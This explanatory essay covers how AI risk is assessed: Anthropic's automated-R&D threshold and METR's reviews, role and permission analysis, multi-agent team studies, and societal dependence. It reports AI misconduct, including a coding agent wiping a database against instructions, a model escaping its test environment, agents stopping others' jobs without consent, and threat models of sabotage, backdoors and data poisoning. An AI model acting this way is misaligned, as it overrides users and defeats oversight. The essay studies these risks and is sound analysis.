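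Saying that a value is "less than two" doesn't tell readers whether it is 1.97 or 1.2, and they would prepare very differently for each. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the models had not.

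The most detailed outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had staff at Anthropic for more than eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews, and examined internal data on benchmarks, computation, headcount and AI use. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3.

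The main published measurement behind this is an index that combines many benchmark scores. Anthropic's scores on it rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. This may be because the index scored Anthropic's earlier models too low, which would make its recent improvement look too steep, or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

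Anthropic's definition compares the current pace with what it would be without significant help from AI, so a doubled pace does not automatically meet it. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace rose from 1 to 2, it would have risen to 1.2 without AI, so AI multiplied it by about 1.7. By this rough estimate, the overall pace would have to reach about 2.7 times the old one before AI had doubled it, which is within METR's range but well above its central estimate. The calculation assumes that AI contributed little before October 2025. If it contributed more, the threshold is closer. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ajeya Cotra of METR read the same assessment alongside the policy and thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

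Anthropic disclosed its decision in filings for a planned public share sale. In *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 2 November, it said that it might "imminently" meet the threshold and admitted that it had once failed to notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. In a second amendment on 10 November, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold. It based this judgement on its general pace and the models it expected to build, rather than on the behaviour of its existing models. A day earlier, it had said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain about this. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading.

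It makes sense to let expectations count, because a company that waits for a benchmark to show faster progress will always act late. By then, the research that caused the progress is over. But an expectation is much harder to check than a measurement. Anthropic did not say in the filing which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when.

### The incentive not to declare

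A developer that declares a threshold crossed usually takes on more obligations. Under version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic plans to respond by logging all critical AI development, searching the logs for threats, including from its own staff, and starting ambitious research projects on security. The rule on outside review of heavily redacted Risk Reports also takes effect. If Anthropic has a clear lead over its competitors, it must delay development until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy approve the reports in which Anthropic states whether these measures apply.

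A company can distort the result without lying. It can ask again only when an answer is alarming, or describe 1.97 as less than 2. Each choice may be defensible by itself, but if most of them lean towards "not crossed", the conclusion will be biased in that direction.

Anthropic declared the threshold crossed before the observed evidence forced it to. This counts in its favour, but by November it also had other incentives. A company that is selling shares has legal reasons to disclose risks, and investors may have welcomed the news. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the original filing as making AI that improves AI the core business plan, with Anthropic warning that it would lose to its rivals without it. The declaration also required less of Anthropic than it might once have, because the company had already turned its most demanding safeguards into recommendations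 for the whole industry. A developer will find it easier to be honest about crossing a threshold that requires little of it, but crossing that threshold also changes less.

### The case for flexible thresholds

Holden Karnofsky, who has worked on the policy at Anthropic, defends flexible thresholds. Anthropic gives several reasons for them in the policy and its changelog. Tests chosen in advance may miss new risks or raise an alarm long before there is real danger. The most accurate tests change often, and new research can make a carefully specified method obsolete. Anthropic once required a sixfold safety margin between the models it had tested and the danger level, then dropped the number because the science could not support such a precise figure.

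The February case supports this defence. If Anthropic had bound itself to its older autonomy tests, it might have had to declare the threshold crossed once Opus 4.6 saturated them, though even METR thought the model very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. False alarms like this waste resources and lead people to ignore later warnings.

Critics object that the developer also decides how to use the flexibility. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic conceded versions of several objections in August but left its conclusions unchanged. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of Anthropic's board, could have requested an outside review of the company's report but had not, and Mowshowitz thought it should next time.

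The critics have the stronger argument about who should decide, though Anthropic has the stronger one about tests. A developer can replace a test that is no longer useful without also changing the definition of the threshold or judging the result alone. Anthropic suggests that it may be sensible to add thresholds that are earlier or easier to measure, with lighter safeguards. Such a threshold would have been useful in August, when the company was very close to a factor of 2 and could only choose between "crossed" and "not crossed".

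### Checks for a reviewer

**Was the threshold fixed before the result?** The reviewer should compare the date of the wording with the date of the evidence. Anthropic's revised definition took effect on July 8, one week before the date for which METR judged the models in the August report. Anthropic published its reasons and the change resolved a real ambiguity, so the timing doesn't prove bad faith. But the change also narrowed the definition. A reviewer should apply the previous wording to the same evidence, and if the result differs, the developer should explain why in its report.

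Before anyone collects evidence, the developer should write down what result would lead it to conclude that the threshold has been crossed. For a survey, this means stating how many people must give which answer. METR recommended offering an option such as "<1% chance", or letting staff enter any percentage. For a measurement of pace, it means stating how sure the developer must be that the pace has doubled. If the interval for the speedup is 1.5 to 2.8 times, a company that acts once a doubling is a serious possibility would act now, while one that requires 95% confidence would not. The lower standard makes more sense for a threshold meant to give early warning.

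**Who saw the evidence, and on what terms?** METR's access improved during 2026 but always came with conditions. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the review of the February report, but it did not, and it made no redactions. In September Anthropic could edit the summary of METR's tests of Claude Opus 5.5, and METR (2026) stated that the work was not meant to verify compliance with any threshold. For the November assessment METR could say where Anthropic had removed something, and it disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the material could speed up other AI developers. That worry is plausible for research methods, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's word. The redacted material includes forecasts for future models, the kind of evidence Anthropic based its 10 November decision on.

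## How to analyse risk from the roles a system is given

Role analysis starts from facts that the buyer of an AI system can find out. A hospital, for example, can learn which patient records the system can open, whether the system can order drugs, and who checks the orders. It cannot find out whether the developer has crossed a threshold for automated research, because it will never see the redacted evidence and probably can't afford its own tests.

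Safety engineers have long analysed risk from the role a system is given. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, give the example of self-driving cars, which engineers assess for particular road layouts, speed limits and weather. The paper calls this "downstream" safety. "Upstream" safety is work on frontier models that isn't limited to one application, such as assessing whether a model could evade human control or explain how to make a bomb.

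*The Loss of Control Playbook*, by Stix and colleagues at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, adapts the downstream approach to AI systems that might escape human control. Its framework consists of the deployment context, the affordances and the permissions. The deployment context combines a use case, such as summarising documents, with an environment, such as an intelligence agency.

### The procedure

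The analyst first lists every place where the system is used. Contracts will show the official uses, but staff may also use the same model through personal accounts, or an update may have added an AI feature to a program the organisation already owns. The list is especially hard to finish for general-purpose systems. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) notes that safety standards already ask organisations to state a system's intended use. Methods for anticipating misuse are much less mature, because what a frontier system can do depends on its prompts, its tools and the other systems around it. Most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems.

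The next step is to describe each use together with its setting. Stix and colleagues contrast two military systems, one that transliterates archives and one used for targeting. An error in the first may leave a wrong word in a file, which a historian can correct later, while an error in the second can kill people within minutes. An analyst who recorded both as "military" would waste effort on the archive system or underestimate the risk from the targeting system. The description should also cover where the output goes. If officers began searching the transliterated documents for the locations of targets, the archive system would contribute to targeting without having been changed.

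Targeting is what Stix and colleagues call a high-stakes deployment context. In such contexts, a malfunction would probably have severe effects, and features such as complexity or a short time to respond make a failure likely to cascade before anyone can stop it. Malfunctions need not be more likely there than elsewhere. Their examples are critical infrastructure, the military, and AI research and development.

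The first two examples are based partly on a review of 130 works, which found only 12 scenarios of lost control concrete enough to estimate their financial cost. Two involved infrastructure and two involved the military, and three of those four came from the same essay. The examples are still reasonable, since governments have long treated infrastructure and military operations as critical, but so few scenarios can't show that other settings are safe. An organisation in the EU would also check the AI Act's list of high-risk uses.

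The analyst then lists the system's affordances and permissions, along with every action each one makes possible, including those nobody intends. An email assistant that can read a user's files can attach any of them to a message. A system that manages cloud accounts could give itself more computing power or wider privileges. A system with permission to run arbitrary code can do so without its overseer's knowledge.

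The analyst then uses this list to ask what a failure would cause. Following the playbook's checklist, the analyst assumes that the system is misaligned or will malfunction and traces every plausible failure, so there is no need to estimate how likely the model is to misbehave. Stix and colleagues grade the results by severity, meaning how many people the failure affects and how badly, and by persistence, meaning how hard it is to interrupt the harm. They separate a "deviation" from loss of control at about $1.4 billion in economic damage, a threshold adapted from a US government risk assessment. One of their examples of a deviation is a coding agent that wiped a production database after its user had told it to change nothing. The $1.4 billion threshold suits a national government, but a far smaller loss could bankrupt a small company, which needs its own scale.

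How fast a failure spreads matters as much as its size. Suppose a system approves 200 supplier payments an hour, and a clerk checks the log at nine each morning. A fault that begins at five in the afternoon could affect 3,200 payments before anyone looks. Limiting the system to 50 payments a night would cut that to 50 without improving the model. The analyst should also find out whether other software acts on the approvals automatically, because the fault would then spread further before the clerk sees it.

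Now the analyst can remove whatever the task does not need. Computer security specialists call this rule least privilege. Stix and colleagues work through the example of an assistant that summarises and answers a user's email.

| Proposed access | Problem | Narrower version |
|---|---|---|
| The internet | The assistant can answer email without it | Remove it |
| Deleting emails | The user could not recover them | Archive them instead |
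| The user's whole file system | A confidential file could go out as an attachment | One folder that only the user can fill, or user approval before sending |
| The whole inbox | Details from one conversation could leak into another | Only the current thread |
| Calendar entries | Private appointments could leak | Only free and busy times |
| Downloading attachments | Malware could infect the computer | No downloads, or only safer file types below a size limit |

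The organisation must also decide whether the assistant may ask for more access later. Allowing this makes the assistant more useful, but a busy user may approve requests without thinking. In a few settings, limiting the system's access is not enough. Stix and colleagues would refuse to let an AI system directly control nuclear weapons, whatever the benefits.

The email example leaves out prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions for the system in a message. This is a serious omission for an assistant that reads mail from strangers. The same cuts to the assistant's access would help, since an attacker can't use it to steal files it can't open. But the analyst should also list everyone whose text the system could read.

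Finally, the organisation repeats the analysis at set intervals and whenever the role changes, for instance when a more capable model takes over or the inbox begins to receive more confidential mail. Dependence on the system can grow even if nobody changes any settings. Because the playbook is about systems that act wrongly, its checklist has no question about systems that stop working. The analyst should therefore also ask what would happen if the system were unavailable for a week.

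### Three reasons not to start from capabilities

Stix and colleagues concede that a framework built on capabilities would be "intuitive and ideal". But they argue that policymakers could not yet use one against loss of control, because researchers disagree about which capabilities matter, what they consist of, and what level of each is dangerous.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI and the 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* differ on which abilities matter. Both mention deception, self-replication and AI research, but the safety report adds persuasion, hacking and several others, while the EU code includes items that are really tendencies, such as seeking power. This disagreement is a fair objection to using capabilities to analyse loss of control. It is a much weaker objection to using them to analyse weapons risks, where analysts can ask what a particular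 attacker lacks.

Researchers also disagree about components. Some think an AI system would have to copy itself to survive and spread outside human control, and others do not. Google DeepMind's researchers first grouped deceptive alignment, in which a model only pretends to share its overseers' aims, with other kinds of deception, and later made it a separate area of research. Such disputes hardly matter for a weak model, because a system that can't work unsupervised for ten minutes will fail on any list of components. They matter more for strong models, which may have most of the components but not all.

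The objection about levels has held up best. When Stix and colleagues wrote, Anthropic had set its first threshold for AI research at the work of a junior researcher, and Google DeepMind had set its threshold at a substantial acceleration of AI progress. Neither company had defined its threshold by loss of control. Anthropic later had difficulty judging its revised threshold, which supports the objection. Thresholds for single abilities also miss combinations, since a model that is fairly good at both hacking and deception may be more dangerous than one that is excellent at only one of them.

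However, role analysis has the same problem of setting levels. Stix and colleagues' open questions include how to measure whether a context is high-stakes and which permissions are strictly necessary in such a context. The analyst also still has to consider capabilities. The checklist covers what behaviour an affordance would unlock "given the AI system capabilities" and whether the system could manipulate people into giving it more access.

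The framework gives advice that remains sound even if the analyst is wrong about the model. Removing an email assistant's ability to delete messages causes almost no inconvenience if the model is harmless and prevents a loss if it isn't, so an organisation can do it before researchers agree about the model.

### What restrictions cost, and when they fail

Most restrictions reduce a system's usefulness more than that one does. If a person has to approve every message, for example, the assistant saves much less time. Stix and colleagues admit that their framework makes systems less useful, and they expect this loss to grow. The better a system becomes, the more an organisation gives up by restricting it, especially if competitors don't restrict theirs.

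They also admit that a much more capable system might persuade or compel people to give it access, or find a way around the limits. In November 2025 they presented this as a longer-term problem, but part of it happened soon afterwards, in the Hugging Face break-in and Kimi K3's escape from its test environment. For systems that are good at hacking, a list of affordances records the access people meant to provide, which may be less than the system can get. The organisation then has to assess capability too, by testing whether its barriers hold against that particular model.

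Because of these limits, Stix and colleagues think society will eventually enter a "state of vulnerability", in which some AI system has enough ability and access to cause loss of control as soon as something goes wrong. They conclude that a disaster is very likely in the end, because nobody can guarantee that nothing will ever go wrong. But the lack of a guarantee is not enough to support that conclusion. A constant 1% chance of disaster each year would add up to about 40% over fifty years, but if safeguards halved that chance every year, the total would never exceed 2%. The forecast therefore depends on whether safeguards improve faster than access grows, which Stix and colleagues do not try to estimate.

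Governments are not well prepared to help. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries from public information and found that fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements in the category that covers limits on permissions and control of deployment. For now, most of this work falls to the organisations that build and use the systems.

### A usage threshold in Anthropic's policy

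Most of Anthropic's safety policy concerns capabilities, but Anthropic heads its list of thresholds "Capability or usage threshold" because one threshold also depends on how AI systems are used. It covers systems that are "highly relied on", have extensive access to sensitive assets, and have a moderate capacity for autonomous action and subterfuge. Together, these conditions must make it plausible that the systems could carry out sabotage that irreversibly and substantially raises the odds of a later global catastrophe.

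A company could cross this threshold by giving an existing model more work and more access, without training a new one. Anthropic expects the threshold to apply first inside large AI companies, where a model could tamper with the training of its successors or with the evidence about their safety. It may later apply in governments.

For such systems, Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that no such sabotage will happen. While the danger is only just plausible, the argument can rest mainly on what the model cannot do. Later it will probably need a mix of restricted access, code review, monitoring, and evidence that the model is not inclined to deceive.

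Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) analysed the risk from Claude Mythos Preview this way. It considered six ways the model might cause harm on its own, including hiding backdoors in code and poisoning the training data of later models. Anthropic judged that such harm would be very unlikely if a model could not reliably do complex technical work and people reviewed everything it did. The risk would be higher if the model did the work of a senior engineer with little oversight.

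Mythos Preview's role helped Anthropic rule out some risks. Only a small set of outside customers had access to the model, so the company left harms from outside use out of the analysis. Inside Anthropic, however, the model worked as an autonomous agent in research, training and security. It had no permission to manage access controls, but it still had the opportunity to take most of the harmful actions Anthropic considered. Anthropic concluded that it could not rule out any of the six risks based on limited affordances alone. It rated the overall risk as very low because of separate evidence about the model's alignment and the company's monitoring and security.

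Anthropic has since decided to restrict a role directly. In November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that, as an experiment, the company would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. The model's capabilities don't change during the wait, but it is not used to help build its successor, the job in which sabotage might do the most lasting damage. How much this achieves depends on what staff learn about the model in that time. They could find a fault that shows up in ordinary testing, but probably not one that appears only after months of use or only during capabilities research.

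### How the arrangement of agents changes the result

The roles discussed so far each belong to a single system. Companies increasingly divide a job among several AI agents, and two studies from 2026 show that the division itself can cause harm.

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared a single agent with a team of one project manager and eight programmers. All the agents in a team ran on the same Claude model. In one task, they had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient costs $4,000, discharging one costs $500, and a missed case is fatal. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient.

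The researchers had made it impossible to meet both goals, so the experiment measured which one the agents would give up. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis. Treating 27 of them and nobody else would cost 27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500 = $144,500, or $1,445 per patient.

The teams sacrificed more patient safety than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the strongest model, the share of sepsis cases the program caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams. The gap was about 35 points with Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, but no more than about 5 with two weaker models. In a second task, the agents had to build a program that recommends popular news articles without spreading misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on this task, at 3 points, while the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17. Nobody could have predicted these results from tests of the model on its own, or predicted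 the results of one task from those of the other.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of each member of a group to leave a problem to the others. Teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, to notice that it was harming patients, and to try to fix it if they noticed. When the researchers controlled for these three behaviours, the average gap shrank from 24 points to 4. In the news task, the same explanation held consistently for only one model. The researchers had another Claude model label the behaviours and told it how each run ended. This may have led it to find more neglect in the bad runs, although it had to support each label with a quotation.

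Several obvious remedies were unreliable, including a group chat and having agents review each other's work, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. Naming one programmer as safety lead, with authority to change any file, worked better, raising the share of sepsis cases caught by 26 points on average compared with the ordinary team. Adding a safety document written by the project manager brought the gain to 32 points. A similar combination worked best when teams of agents wrote consulting proposals, some of them for ethically dubious clients. The study covers only Claude models, so other companies' models may respond differently.

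These results complicate the advice to cut every system's access to the minimum. The programmers in the ordinary team could already edit files in a shared workspace. The safety lead received a duty and authorisation but no new tool, so a list of affordances would look the same for both teams. An analyst who narrows each agent's task should check that some agent or person still has the job of testing the whole system and permission to repair it.

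In that study all the agents worked towards the same goals. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) looked at agents that serve different people but share a resource. It used 77 scenarios in four settings and tested up to five models in each. Either a single agent, the coordinator, served everyone, or each person had a separate agent, with or without a way to message the others. The table gives the results for Claude Opus 5 in three of the settings, as a percentage of the best possible outcome.

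| Shared resource | One agent for everyone | One agent each, with messages |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' computing budget | 64% | 30% |
| Queue for adding code before a release | 92% | 81% |
| Appointments at a full clinic | 84% | 71% |

In the fourth setting, which involved shared food orders and bookings, the coordinator honoured a user's special request about twice as often as the separate agents did.

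The failures had different causes. With the computing budget, many agents in large teams did nothing. The share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. At the clinic, some urgent patients' details arrived over several calls. In 80% of the cases where Opus 5 teams failed these patients, one agent had all the relevant facts by the end, so sharing more information would often not have helped. Instructions to book urgent patients the same day, along with related rules, raised the team's overall clinic score from 71% to 95%, above the coordinator's.

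The food orders and bookings are the most useful case for an analyst of permissions, because a condition on using the checkout permission helped much more than restricting who held it. The agent that completed the order had nearly always been sent the special request, but it often completed the order before the message reached its context, the text it was working from. When Paliskara and colleagues reran the failed cases, Opus 5 teams succeeded in 46% of them with nothing changed, 47% when only a lead agent could check out, and 73% when the software blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages.

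Where the agents belong to different people or companies, there may be nobody with the authority to appoint a single coordinator for all of them. A coordinator also sees every user's requests and controls the whole resource, so a single malfunction could harm every user. An organisation that adopts one to get better results should assess it as a new role with higher stakes.

### Whether safety is a property of the model

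If the same model can be much safer alone than in a team, testing the model cannot show whether a deployment is safe. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor had already argued more broadly in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024) that it is a mistake to treat safety as belonging to the model. They compared trying to make a model that nobody can misuse to trying to make a computer "that can't be used for bad things". They think this mistake explains much of what the field does. For example, companies spend heavily on attacking their own models before release to find weaknesses, and policymakers look for a level of training computation above which to intervene, without a meaningful basis for choosing one.

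The comparison works well for ordinary abilities. A polite email asking a customer to confirm some bank details could read the same whether it came from the bank or a thief. A model that sees only the request cannot tell which, but the bank's security staff might. The comparison is weaker for rare abilities such as designing a new pathogen. Most users would lose little if a model could not do that, but an attacker might be left without the one thing they still needed.

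The experiments on shared resources also show that the choice of model matters within a fixed arrangement. In the computing setting, Paliskara and colleagues gave all the models the same tools. The GPT and Qwen models stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent about 4 to 7 times per run, Sonnet 5 did so about 0.6 times, and Opus 5 never did. The operator could have prevented this by letting each agent control only its own user's jobs, or reduced it by choosing another model. *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024), a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or the setting, and that blanket statements in either direction are unhelpful.

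Role analysis is least useful when a developer publishes a model's weights, as Moonshot does, because the developer cannot list, let alone remove, the affordances of a copy on a stranger's computer. Any other developer is in the same position if its weights are stolen. Someone who stole a new model from Anthropic on its first day could use it for capabilities research that afternoon, while Anthropic itself would still have 13 days to wait.

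## How to assess dependence across a society

An organisation that reviews its own AI system can ask whether it would cope if the system failed. Forty organisations could each correctly conclude that they would cope, yet be unable to if all their systems failed together, because they were counting on the same help.

AI can also harm people whom a review leaves out. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) describes simulations in which an AI assistant helped one person while a bystander shared the same space. The bystander lost influence over events in 27% to 96% of the settings, depending on the assistant's objective and abilities. The highest figure came from an assistant that tried to infer what its user wanted and help with it, which is what most buyers would ask for. A simple simulation can't show how often this happens in real offices, but a reviewer who asked only whether the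 user got good help would have missed the bystander's loss.

### What an outage would cost

Dependence on an AI system is easiest to measure where someone can count the work that would go undone without it. In a hypothetical benefits office, an AI system handles 800 of the 1,000 decisions made each day, and staff handle the rest. If the system failed, staff could handle 300 of its decisions a day by putting off other tasks. The other 500 would wait, so an outage of ten working days would leave a backlog of 5,000 decisions.

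The ten days are the time the office needs to repair or replace the system. If switching suppliers took thirty days, the backlog would be 15,000. The office should also sort its decisions by how long they can wait, since 5,000 late address changes may do less harm than fifty late emergency payments.

The backlog remains when the system comes back. If the contract limits the system to 800 decisions a day, staff have to clear the backlog themselves, at the same rate of 300 extra decisions a day. Now suppose that over two years the most experienced staff leave and the others rarely decide a case without the system's help.

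| Extra decisions staff can make per day | Backlog after ten days | Working days to clear it |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 5,000 | 17 |
| 200 | 6,000 | 30 |
| 100 | 7,000 | 70 |

From the top row to the bottom row, the backlog grows by 40%, but recovery takes about four times as long. The model is the same in every row, so no test of it would reveal the change.

Staff may not notice their own dependence. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) describes an experiment in which people who had played a game with AI help then played without it. They did not reliably do better than people who had never had the help, but they rated their own success higher. An office would learn more by switching the system off for a day and counting the decisions staff make than by asking them how they would manage.

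Reviews of individual offices can miss shared dependence. Suppose forty such offices contract with the same staffing agency, which can supply enough people in total for 500 decisions a day. One office would need exactly that much help during an outage, so each office's reviewer concludes that an outage would cause no backlog. But if all forty offices use the same model and it fails everywhere, they will need help with 20,000 decisions a day and get help with 500. After ten days, the combined backlog will be 195,000 decisions. A reviewer could find this problem only by asking who else relies on the agency and the model.

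### Evidence that people lose skills

The best-known evidence on how far staff skills would decline comes from colonoscopy, where AI can mark possible growths on the doctor's screen. Budzyń and colleagues published a study of four Polish centres in 2025. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, they examined 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after their centres introduced it. The share in which the doctor found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

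The doctors may have become less skilled because they got used to AI, but comparing two periods cannot prove it, since anything else that changed between them could also explain the drop. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) points out that the patients differed in ways that affect detection, that the researchers did not report how long doctors spent looking, and that detection of advanced growths did not fall significantly.

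Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The six experienced doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more in 28.3% of patients before they had AI and 27.2% after losing it, not a significant change. The seven less experienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI. Their rate fell to 36.3% without it, which was about the same as at the start once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients and doctors.

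These results are less reassuring than they look. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. AI also made no measurable difference to these doctors' detection rate while they had it, so they may never have come to rely on it. Unlike the Polish study, *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found better results in later colonoscopies among those who had trained with AI, though it was a small retrospective study of six endoscopists.

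Experiments outside medicine give stronger causal evidence, although the tasks are small. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports an experiment in which 85 people had AI help with reading problems until the researchers removed it, and 83 others worked without it. On the last three problems, the people who had lost AI help solved 76% on average, compared with 89% for the others. The group that lost AI help also skipped more problems, so they may have been less willing to try as well as less able, and both effects would hurt an office's work during an AI outage.

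*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a similar gap, but the evidence is weaker. People who had asked for AI help with logic puzzles later got 3.42 items a minute right on their own, compared with 3.86 for people who had not asked. Participants chose whether to ask, and weaker solvers may have been more likely to.

Some people may never acquire the skill. *Brainrot* (2026) describes a study by Shen and Tamkin of 52 novice software engineers, in which those with AI understood the concepts less well and were worse at reading and debugging code. This could matter more to a society than experts losing their skills, because experts can practise, but a profession that has stopped training beginners will eventually have nobody to teach them. Each employer can overlook the problem for years by hiring people trained elsewhere.

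These studies give the benefits office a reason to repeat its one-day test every year, but none gives a rate of decline that the office could put into its table.

### From lost skills to lost influence

An outage shows how much people depend on AI, but it doesn't measure gradual disempowerment, in which institutions come to need people less. That process could continue for decades without an outage.

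Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, gave an early account in *What failure looks like* (2019). Christiano expected AI to make society much better at reaching goals that are easy to measure. A police force using trial and error to reduce reported crimes, for example, might end up discouraging people from reporting them. For a while people would notice such problems and choose better measures. Eventually the system would become too complex for them to correct, and human intentions would have little effect on where society went. Christiano also described a more sudden ending, in which many automated systems fail together during a war or another crisis and people depend on them too heavily to recover.

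Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) describes a scenario in which companies automate their management because those that don't will fall behind. The most automated companies trade increasingly with one another, until they form a "production web" that no longer needs people and slowly uses up the land, water and air that people need to live. Critch tells several versions, which differ in whether managers or engineers lose their jobs first and whether banks automate or get left behind, but the outcome is the same. He compares this to a group walking to a restaurant, who will keep going if one of them wanders off. If Critch is right, correcting one AI system or company, or reviewing deployments one at a time, will not be enough without also reducing the competitive pressure.

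*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) begins with the question of why institutions serve people now, which neither account explains in much detail. People influence institutions deliberately by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. But institutions also need people's work and consent. A government that ruins its citizens loses tax revenue and risks its soldiers refusing orders. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this need protects people more than their deliberate actions do, and that it is easy to overlook because it has always existed.

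AI can replace people one task at a time, even if nobody wants the overall result. A company that insists on human approval for every purchase may lose business to one that doesn't, and a government may automate its army because it fears that its rivals will.

As institutions come to need people less, they have less reason to treat them well. The closest existing example is the rentier state, which lives on income such as oil revenue and depends less on taxing its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues note that such states can become more independent of their people, and they expect something similar where governments live mainly on taxes from AI profits. Existing institutions also matter, since Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. But a state with enough AI could depend on its people even less than the richest oil state does, because it might not need human police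 officers.

The loss in one part of society then spreads to others. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays every citizen an income. This replaces the lost wages, but citizens now rely for their living on a government that no longer needs them for revenue. Kulveit and colleagues call this a shifted burden, since the protection people used to have in the economy now depends entirely on politics. Meanwhile, the companies can spend some of their profits lobbying against limits on AI.

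At the end of the process, people can no longer control resources or influence what happens. They might live comfortably for a long time, while the economy grows and regular elections change very little. In the worst case, businesses run by AI outbid them for land and energy, and they can't afford necessities.

Throughout this process, every AI system could do exactly what its owner asked, so tests of capability or propensity might find nothing wrong. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* therefore focuses much of its approach to managing this risk on how society adopts AI and whether people can still meet their needs.

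### Advice and companionship

Kulveit and colleagues extend the argument to personal life, where AI can offer more patience and affection than most people can get from one another. Many young people already use it this way. In a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, 68% had asked AI for advice and 33% had used it as a companion (Gault, 2026, *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*).

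Those who used AI as a friend also reported more loneliness. The researchers warn that they cannot tell whether lonely people turn to AI, whether AI affects their social lives, or whether something else explains both. About 93% of all respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship, so AI has evidently not replaced friends for most of them. The figures also don't measure dependence, which would require knowing what these young people would lose if the AI disappeared.

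In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one. The fourteen-day group became less lonely than the one-day group (β = −0.10, p = 0.03), and a difference remained two weeks after they had started using AI again. The fourteen-day group also saw more people in person and spent more time socialising.

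Random assignment makes it likely that the break caused the difference, though participants knew which group they were in, which may have affected their answers. Most participants (84%) used AI most often for productivity, so the result is not mainly about companionship. During the break, some asked other people for help with tasks they would otherwise have given to AI. When they had AI, they needed those people less. This is the mechanism Kulveit and colleagues describe, on a very small scale, and it was reversible within two weeks.

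People can take advice from AI without losing power. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with chatbots, treats deference as harmful only when it has certain effects, such as leaving people with a distorted picture of reality or value judgements that are not really their own. A teenager who asks AI how to apologise to a friend, and then apologises, may be better off. The 68% figure does not show how many teenagers are like this one and how many no longer make any decision alone.

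### Can society correct course?

For outages, a high level of dependence doesn't prove there is a problem, since people also depend on electricity and few of them want to give it up. The benefits office may be right to accept the risk of a 5,000-case backlog if the AI saves enough time in ordinary weeks, and it can use the figure mainly to decide how much to spend on backups. The comparison with electricity is weaker for gradual disempowerment, because electricity never gave employers in general a way to do without employees. Kulveit and colleagues argue that earlier machines took over narrow tasks and people moved on to work the machines could not do, while AI may compete with people at nearly all cognitive work.

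There is more disagreement about whether markets and voters would correct the problem. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises gradual scenarios for depicting feedback that only makes matters worse and a society that slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Historically, people have fought over new technologies and changed how societies used them. The criticism is a little unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who spend a section on why checks and balances might fail, though they show only that failure is possible and don't estimate how likely it is. Jedlička does not expect a smooth correction either, and thinks the mere expectation of very advanced AI could set off serious social conflict.

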